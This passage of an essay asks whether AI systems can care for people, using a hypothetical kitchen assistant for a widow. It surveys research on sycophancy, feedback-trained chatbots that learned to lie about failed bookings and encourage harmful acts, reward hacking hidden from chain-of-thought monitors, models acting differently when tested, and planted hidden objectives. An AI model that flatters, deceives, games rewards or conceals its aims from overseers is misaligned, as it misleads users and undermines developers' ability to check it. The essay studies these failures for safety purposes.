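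OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, but none of the tests a model must pass before release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial measured much the same user reaction that the training had rewarded, so its good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

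By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

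### What people approve of

Rewarding approval would be fairly safe if people gave high ratings only to advice that was good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disagreed with it. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to respond in one of these two ways.

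The table shows the estimated effects of affirming replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
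| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People rated the affirming replies as better and were more willing to come back, although those replies left them less ready to apologise. Many also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that the harm came from the agreement rather than the friendliness. However, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for a friendly tone makes models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for adding warmth said to leave every fact unchanged.

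Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so feeling more in the right wasn't always a mistake. The researchers also tested 11 chatbots of the GPT-4o generation, which affirmed the poster in 51 per cent of Reddit disputes where other users had found the poster at fault. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

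Ratings from everyday use suggest the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave someone with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. The widow, for example, might send her daughter a message exactly as Claude wrote it, although it says things she wouldn't have said. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

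Because most of those conversations had no rating, Sharma and colleagues separately sampled more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk had an above-average share of thumbs-up. So did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when people had acted on Claude's words or judgments against their own values, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. Some of these people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me".

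Users who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can give a low rating for a harm they notice, but someone who holds a false belief thinks it is true.

### Uptake is not approval

Kittay's requirement of uptake is met when the widow accepts what happened as care, whether or not she likes it. She may snap at the carer for looking in the fridge, then eat the soup and tell her sister that somebody is keeping an eye on her. She may also like something without accepting it as care, as when she calls the kitchen assistant a treasure for letting her go to bed hungry.

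A carer and an optimiser also use the same reaction differently. Suppose a visit has an even chance of meeting the widow's need. She says thank you after 90 per cent of the visits that meet it and, out of politeness, after 60 per cent of those that don't. A thank-you then raises the probability that the visit met her need from 50 to 60 per cent, while the lack of one lowers it to 20 per cent. A good carer will therefore learn more from a missing thank-you than from a thank-you, and will have a reason to check again what the widow needs.

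Suppose a developer rewards the kitchen assistant each time the widow thanks it. At present she does so after 75 per cent of its visits. If it met her need every time, the rate would rise to 90 per cent. But if it learned a goodbye so charming that she thanked it after 98 per cent of visits, whether or not they had helped, it would score higher. Her thanks would then no longer show whether it had met her need. Her reaction is useful evidence only while it differs between good and bad visits, but the reward depends on how often she thanks the assistant. This is another case of Goodhart's law, though here the measure that stops being informative is the widow's own response.

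Training can produce such a goodbye without any plan to influence her, because it reinforces whatever scored well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. When a booking tool failed, users tended to rate the chatbot lower if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, some users rewarded encouragement to take drugs or steal. The chatbot learned to encourage them even when they were only 2 per cent of users, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues accept that most real people don't give feedback like this. But if a few do, a developer who looks at average behaviour could easily miss how the chatbot treats them.

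### Conditions for a trustworthy reaction

A developer could try to collect reactions that are harder for the carer to influence. It seems to matter that the reaction comes after a delay, that the person has had a chance to reflect, that she gives it independently of the carer, and that she is free to refuse.

A delay gives consequences time to appear. If someone asks the widow on Sunday about Tuesday's visit, she will know whether she woke up hungry. The low ratings from people who regretted sending Claude's messages suggest that waiting can help with harms like this. It may not help if the assistant persuaded her that old people need very little food, because by Sunday she may believe it more firmly. A developer also can't treat every later reaction as a considered one. Returning to the assistant is a later reaction, but people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to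 return to the chatbot that flattered them.

People may need information that the conversation left out before they can reflect on it properly. Sycophantic replies in those experiments mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, so someone who thinks back over such a chat has little information with which to correct the impression it gave. The widow could reflect properly if somebody told her that the assistant had known about the full fridge and said nothing. She might then be angry, or say this was exactly what she wanted. Either answer would be more useful than a thumbs-up given that night. But it would be unkind to ask a woman widowed two months ago to review her evenings regularly.

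Independence means that the assistant doesn't collect the rating and that the widow's answer doesn't affect anything she depends on. A niece could ask her, or a researcher she will never meet again. This protects her answer from pressure but doesn't undo what the assistant did to her mood or beliefs beforehand. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested something similar when they replaced the simulated person's own score with a rating by a separate model that wasn't told what the person wanted. Under the person's own score, training on a mix with half validation-seekers had raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 17 points more than training on a mix with none. With the separate rater, the gap was still 13 points. The rater's input showed how pleased the person sounded, which probably influenced its rating. A nurse who judged the visit from a transcript full of the widow's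 thanks might be influenced in the same way.

Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to build into a reward. In RLVER, a simulated person who is upset enough breaks off the conversation, and the model gets almost no reward. A kitchen assistant trained this way would be rewarded for keeping the widow from ever telling it to mind its own business, for instance by never raising anything she might object to. If the developer left refused conversations out of the training, the assistant could raise its average reward by provoking her to refuse on evenings that were going badly. A fixed, middling reward for respecting a refusal would avoid both extremes, but someone would have to choose the amount. If it were higher than what the assistant usually earned by asking about supper, the assistant would learn to get itself sent away.

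### Better signals

Defenders of this kind of training can fairly blame its failures on poor signals, and some evidence supports them. Training without validation-seekers left the Qwen model's endorsement unchanged, so reacting to people's feelings doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, choosing the reply it scored highest from up to 32 barely changed how common such answers were. Raw thumbs-up ratings seemed to favour them. A better signal therefore removed most of the bias towards disempowering answers but created no bias against them.

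Adding safeguards to a poor signal has worked less well. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to their chatbot's training, and in other runs used a language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The safety training also improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests without removing much of the harmful behaviour.

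Cheng and colleagues want developers to optimise for long-term social outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. None of these experiments trained a model on what real people thought after weeks of reflection, so the best version of the defence remains untested. RLFF-ESC accounts for later effects, but only those a simulator can predict. It would be easier to leave out people who want validation, but the developer would then be deciding that their reactions don't count, and some of them did nothing wrong.

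Collecting enough considered judgments is also difficult. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used 12,800 conversations in each full training run, from 100 rounds of four attempts with each of 32 simulated people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many delayed ratings, though far fewer from recently bereaved women in their eighties. And if the widow said after a month that she was glad to have had the assistant, her answer would cover some thirty evenings and wouldn't show whether the assistant had been right to mention the fridge on the first.

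## Whether behaviour that looks like care is enough

Suppose the kitchen assistant treats the widow well for a whole month. It mentions her untouched meals without accusing her, leaves her alone when she needs it, and helps her start ringing her sister again. Many people would still deny that it cares about her. They might mean that it feels nothing, that her good doesn't guide its behaviour, or that it deceives her into thinking somebody cares.

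Feeling for someone, being guided by their needs and being honest with them can each occur without the others. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing for a patient and still be guided by what he needs. A swindler may grow fond of a widow while cheating her out of her savings. An assistant that tells people plainly what it is does not deceive them, whatever goes on inside it.

Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, raises all three worries about care robots. Many elderly users try to help a robot that seems lost, or think that it prefers one person to another. Respess objects that if the appearance of emotion counted as connection, we might have to approve of "sociopathic caregiving". He also doubts that robots can identify with what they supposedly care about, or improvise as a relationship changes. *Can AIs Care About Us, and Should We Care About Them?* treats people's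 habit of projecting an inner life onto machines as more pressing than whether the machines have one.

The claim about guidance matters most directly to training. Developers have no way to score feeling, and they can reduce deception with fairly plain rules, such as never letting the assistant pass as a person. But an assistant that aims at the widow's approval will eventually act differently from one that aims at her good, and she may go hungry as a result. Feeling would matter to training indirectly if a carer couldn't keep acting for someone's good without it.

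### What caring might add to conduct

In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Harry Frankfurt held that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so he is worse off when it does badly and better off when it does well. Caring also has to last, whereas wanting can be momentary. Sometimes caring leaves a person feeling that he has no choice, and Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther saying "Here I stand; I can do no other." A carer who cared about the widow in this way would find it hard to walk out past the full fridge, even if nobody would ever know.

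The kitchen assistant fits part of this description rather well. Its weights stay the same from one evening to the next, so the tendencies it got from training last until the next update, although without a memory it would have no record of having met her. But it has no obvious stake in her. If she falls ill, nothing we know of goes worse for the assistant. Reward during training doesn't give it a stake either, since it only adjusts the weights.

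John Haugeland put this complaint bluntly in 1979, when he wrote that computers "don't give a damn". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* notes that he was drawing on Martin Heidegger, who thought people always find themselves in a world where things matter to them. Haugeland wanted to explain why computers couldn't understand ordinary language. He thought readers follow a story partly because they have lives that can go well or badly. Language models have weakened that argument, since they explain jokes and fables competently and nobody has shown that anything matters to them. But his remark still describes what caring is. A system could understand exactly why a widow avoids the table where her husband sat and still be indifferent.

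Other philosophers think of caring as a stable set of dispositions. Agnieszka Jaworska, in "Caring and Internality" (2007), describes it as a pattern of emotions and desires that responds reliably to changing circumstances. Someone who cares about a friend worries when the friend is ill, wants to help, and is relieved when she recovers. Jaworska doesn't think this requires reflecting on one's own desires, so small children and many people with Alzheimer's disease can care about others. The widow who strokes a carer's sleeve in the care home may well care about the carer.

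On Jaworska's account, a machine without emotions wouldn't care about anyone. But a developer can still test for the reliability the account describes, though this is less than caring. A system's conduct is reliably guided by the widow's good if that conduct would change with how she is actually doing, across a wide range of circumstances.

### When human carers perform

People also give care without feeling it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines for *The Managed Heart* (1983), and she used the term "emotional labour" for managing feelings as part of a paid job. Workers do this through surface acting, which changes only what they show, or deep acting, in which they try to change what they feel. Delta taught deep acting by asking trainees to think of the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests.

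Nursing researchers soon applied the idea to wards. Pam Smith, in *The Emotional Labour of Nursing* (1992), followed student nurses in London and found that the sister in charge of a ward largely set its emotional tone. Sharon Bolton (2000) studied gynaecology nurses in an English hospital and argued that much of their emotional work was a gift to patients, beyond what the hospital asked for. Eric Larson and Xin Yao (2005) advised doctors to aim for deep acting but rely on surface acting when they can't understand or feel with a patient. They evidently thought performed empathy was better for the patient than none.

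A meta-analysis by Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe (2011), covering many service jobs, found that workers who did more surface acting tended to be more exhausted and strained. Deep acting had much weaker links with strain, and workers who did more of it tended to have more satisfied customers. These are correlations, and pleasant customers probably make deep acting easier.

Performed care may or may not count as care, because people perform it for different reasons. A nurse who smiles at a widow's story for the sixth time may be surface acting, showing a feeling she doesn't have, but she does it because the widow needs company. A nurse who smiles because a manager counts smiles might look just the same. People usually forgive the first nurse her lack of feeling because they assume she would notice if the widow stopped eating. They also know how she treats rude patients and what she does when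 no one is around. A developer who has seen the assistant only when it behaved well has no comparable knowledge of it.

### How people rate a machine's empathy

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. The questions came from real patients, through hospital messages, online forums or live conversations. In 13 studies, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the humans. In the other two, they rated human dermatologists as more empathetic.

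The pooled analysis put ChatGPT ahead by 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73 times in 100. In all but one study, the raters didn't know which replies came from the chatbot.

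However, none of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. They were clinicians, students, lay people or patients standing in for others, and they judged only text. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular clinic.

The human competition was sometimes weak. In the earliest study, which used a forum where doctors answer strangers for free, raters called 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies empathetic and only 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. A doctor typing two lines between patients is unlikely to seem as empathetic as a program that can write two hundred words in seconds. Howick, who co-wrote the review, takes the result mainly as a criticism of health systems and says in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that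 we have turned doctors into robots.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked at what the replies contain. In their first study, three models and people with a background in psychology answered 101 posts from people seeking support. Raters again preferred the models' replies, which averaged 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71 for the human replies. The researchers then labelled each phrase with the tactic it used, such as paraphrasing, reassurance or advice.

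Between 88 and 92 per cent of the models' replies contained the same opening sequence, compared with only 61 per cent of the human ones. The sequence restates what the person said and validates their feelings, may add sympathy or encouragement, and then moves on to advice and information. Longer versions of this template covered most of the text in most of the models' replies. The models asked a question in only 1 to 11 per cent of replies. This might be partly because each had to write a single reply, and the models were older than the current ones.

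The template would give the widow a reply such as "You've had a long day, it makes sense that you're tired, try to have something small before bed." Each phrase is kind, but the reply would suit almost anyone, whereas Noddings's carer would have begun with a question. A model would write the same reply if it had learned the form of sympathetic messages without learning to find out why this woman isn't eating.

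### The same words under a different label

Unlike the raters in a blind study, the widow would normally know whether she is talking to a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some that a human had written it and others that an AI had.

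People found a reply more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human wrote it, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Those who suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped the supposed human rated the reply lower. Labelling a reply as human or AI mattered most when the reply stressed shared feeling and care. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI.

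The effect is modest. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, puts it at 0.34 standard deviations in the first study, which had about 800 people. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a randomly chosen person told "human" would give a higher rating than one told "AI" about 60 times in 100. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* adds that the exchanges were brief, so the label might matter more or less after months of daily conversation.

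A newer result points partly the other way. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. Readers judged GPT-4's advice better (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), and the authorship label made no significant difference. A second experiment with 500 people found the same overall pattern. The label may have had less effect because the researchers had picked the texts that seemed most human, and because participants were reading advice meant for somebody else. GPT-4's advice did score slightly lower when people thought it came from an AI (3.91 against 4.13), which is the direction Rubin and colleagues found.

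Festor and colleagues also asked readers whether the author of a reply seemed motivated to engage with the friend empathetically. GPT-4 scored 4.23 and the human writers 3.92. But the friend was imaginary, so neither the model nor the people had anyone to be concerned about, and readers were rating how concerned the replies sounded. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would make it sound more concerned, but couldn't use them to find out whether it had any concern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests asking people more specific questions than whether a reply was empathetic, such as whether it showed that they had been understood.

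The label experiments are awkward for the view that uptake makes an action care. The words and their source were the same in both groups, but people took the words up less readily when they knew the source. The swindler's case raises the same problem. If uptake alone were enough, a developer could turn the assistant's replies into care by lying about who wrote them. Kittay avoids this by also requiring the right intention, but then ratings from people who don't know the source can't show that care took place. Nearly every study in which the machine was rated higher relied on such ratings.

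A rating isn't the same as uptake, but Rubin's results suggest that the widow would lose most when the benefit depends on what someone else feels for her, as with company but not soup.

### One good record, several goals

A month of good evenings, like the recordings of carers who stayed for tea, has more than one possible explanation. The assistant might have learned to pursue the widow's good, to please her, or to earn high marks from graders. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour during training. Noticing the fridge helps her, often makes her grateful, and scores well under the rubric.

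Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed how this happens in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022). They trained a program on a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, always placed at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned identical rewards, so nothing in training favoured the goal the researchers intended. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the mistake became less common.

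The same point can be put in terms of probability. After each evening,

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | guided by her good) / P(behaviour | guided by her approval)

If an assistant guided by her good and one guided by her approval would both mention the fridge 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such evenings wouldn't change the odds. Now suppose she has made it clear that she'll be cross if anyone brings up food. An assistant guided by her good might still bring it up 90 per cent of the time, and one guided by her approval only 30 per cent. If the assistant does bring up food, that triples the odds that it is guided by her good rather than her approval.

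The problem gets worse with more capable models, which may detect that they are being tested. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* summarises an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Schoen thinks current models mostly pursue rewards and graders' approval and aren't working towards a lasting hidden goal. But he says a model with such a goal could in principle look the same as one merely gaming a test.

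*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement could come from a change in what the models aim at, or from training that covered more of the ways to cheat.

How a trained trait carries over to unfamiliar cases seems to depend on the apparent reason for the behaviour that developers reward, as well as on the behaviour itself. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. The same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class.

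This gives some support to Anthropic's practice of explaining its reasons to Claude. Examples in which a carer stays for tea *because* the widow hasn't eaten might produce a different disposition from examples that give no reason for her staying. But the experiment was about harm, and kindness may not generalise as easily as malice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a given trait more common. A developer could use a similar method to check, before releasing an assistant, whether training was making it more concerned with approval.

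### Reading the model's reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer might hope to find the assistant's aim there. A line such as "she'll like me more if I drop the subject" would be hard to misread. The obvious next step is to penalise the model for such reasoning, but an accident at Google has shown how that can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the hacks became 26 per cent more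 common, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage and points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already unusually able to control what it wrote in its reasoning. A developer who punished the kitchen assistant for writing about approval could end up with one that seeks approval just as much and never mentions it.

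Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has put pressure on it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes an experiment that asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13 per cent in one model and 0.04 per cent in the best. So the reasoning is often informative, but it isn't a complete record of what produced the answer. People's explanations of their own behaviour can mislead in the same way. For example, a carer may say she left early out of respect for a widow when she wanted to catch her bus.

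Researchers can also examine the patterns of activity inside a model that accompany its behaviour. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes measurements of one Anthropic model in which an internal signal associated with desperation rose before the model took a shortcut and fell afterwards. Akulakov compares this to a developer who has been stuck for hours, but the signal needn't involve any feeling. It would still be useful to the model's developers because it changed before the behaviour did.

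A stronger demonstration comes from "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment used only one model, with a deliberately planted goal, but it suggests that a system's aims can leave traces that its conversation doesn't reveal.

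### Maternal instincts and the intelligence of care

In calling for AI that cares about people, Hinton assumes that good behaviour won't be enough. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI systems. He expects them to become cleverer than people and to want more control, so he doubts that people can keep them submissive. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

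Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, was more sympathetic. He compared the proposal with his own idea of giving machines fixed objectives, including empathy and deference to people, much as evolution built drives into animals.

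Care ethicists have further reasons for doubt. Ruddick argued that maternal thinking comes from the practice of raising children, so an instinct would supply at most the motive. Mothers with the usual instincts sometimes neglect their babies or misread them. The widow is also an adult, and a maternal machine might make her decisions for her, as Darwall's parents do for the toddler who won't eat his broccoli. Still, Hinton is right that if a system can outwit every test, its makers have to rely on its aims, because they can no longer correct its behaviour. His critics tend to overlook this.

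The psychologist Alison Gopnik also starts from caregiving, but in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* she describes care as a neglected form of intelligence. Most theories of morality imagine independent people who trade off their interests, whereas a father's interests expand to include those of his helpless infant. Gopnik thinks this takes considerable skill. The aim of this care is to turn someone who can't yet make decisions into someone who can, including decisions the parent dislikes.

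In Gopnik's essay, the parents are mostly people. She thinks that if truly autonomous machines arrive, we will have to care for them and help them form their own goals. Hinton makes the machine the mother. But Gopnik's description of what carers do applies in either case, and it answers Li's complaint better than Hinton's does, because it includes respect for the other person's agency as part of the skill of caring.

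Part of this can be measured. "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" (2020), by Yuqing Du, Stas Tiomkin and colleagues, trained assistants to increase a person's ability to affect her surroundings, without guessing what she wanted to do. In the simplest case, if the widow can reliably bring about any of four suppers, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If soup arrives whatever she does, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A score like this favours an assistant that helps her cook again over one that cooks for her. But it would also favour filling her kitchen with gadgets, and it counts a choice she has no use for as much as one she longs for. Gopnik's teachers and parents know which abilities are worth having for a particular pupil or child, and the formula leaves this knowledge out.

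### Tests that could tell guidance from imitation

The assistant's behaviour on ordinary evenings doesn't show which of the possible goals it has, so a tester has to create evenings on which those goals would lead to different behaviour. Each test below changes one thing, and an assistant guided by the widow's needs should then respond differently from one that imitates carers or seeks approval.

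| Test | What the tester changes | If need guides the assistant | If habit or approval guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated need | The fridge is full or nearly empty, while her words stay the same | It asks about food far more often when the meals are untouched | It asks about equally often in both cases |
| Need against approval | She is warm when it drops the subject and curt when it doesn't | It still raises the subject, tactfully, and accepts a refusal | It learns to keep quiet |
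| No observer | It has good reason to think that nobody will record or score the evening | It checks on her as carefully as usual | It takes less trouble |
| Unusual receiver | She can't bear sympathy, or she communicates only by gesture | It drops the usual phrases and finds another way to learn what she needs | It offers the usual phrases |

The test of unstated need works best if the tester varies her tone as well as the fridge, which gives four kinds of evening. Suppose the assistant asks about food on these shares of them:

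| | She sounds sad | She sounds cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Meals untouched | 90% | 35% |
| Meals eaten | 85% | 30% |

The fridge makes a difference of 5 points, and the widow's tone makes a difference of 55. The assistant has learned that people ask sad widows whether they are eating. Anyone who heard it only on evenings when she sounded sad and the fridge was full would have thought it very attentive. A good carer would also respond to her tone, because it is some evidence of need, but would pay more attention to the food than this assistant does.

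People with unusual needs matter here because a model has seen few examples of caring for them. It can fall back on what carers usually do, or work out what this person needs. No standard phrase would have helped Peggy when she followed Sesha's eyes to the falling leaf. A tester could describe a similar scene, with the important detail among a dozen others, and see whether the model picks it out. The details would have to be new, because the model has probably learned from the books that contain Kittay's story.

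Human carers should take the same tests. Some would fail, particularly the test about approval, and a developer who demanded perfection from a machine would be holding it to a higher standard than any agency holds its staff. The carers' results would also show whether a test is fair. If experienced carers don't ask about food on the evenings when the tester expects them to, the tester may have misjudged the need.

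Suppose an assistant guided by people's needs is three times as likely to pass each of three independent tests as one guided by their approval. If an assistant passes all three, the odds that it is guided by need rise from even to 27 to 1. This calculation leaves out an assistant that recognises tests and behaves well in them. It would also pass all three, so the results don't count against that possibility. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real interactions, and can compare the results with the assistant's behaviour in ordinary use. As with any other measure, passing the tests will show less once developers train on them.

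A more direct experiment would change the model rather than the details of the evening. Researchers can already find and change some of a model's internal representations. If they suppressed the representation of "she hasn't eaten", an assistant guided by her need should stop asking about supper. An assistant that wanted approval might stop too, if it had learned that graders like the question. So researchers would also have to suppress the assistant's expectation of praise, while leaving its representation of her hunger intact, and see whether it still asked.
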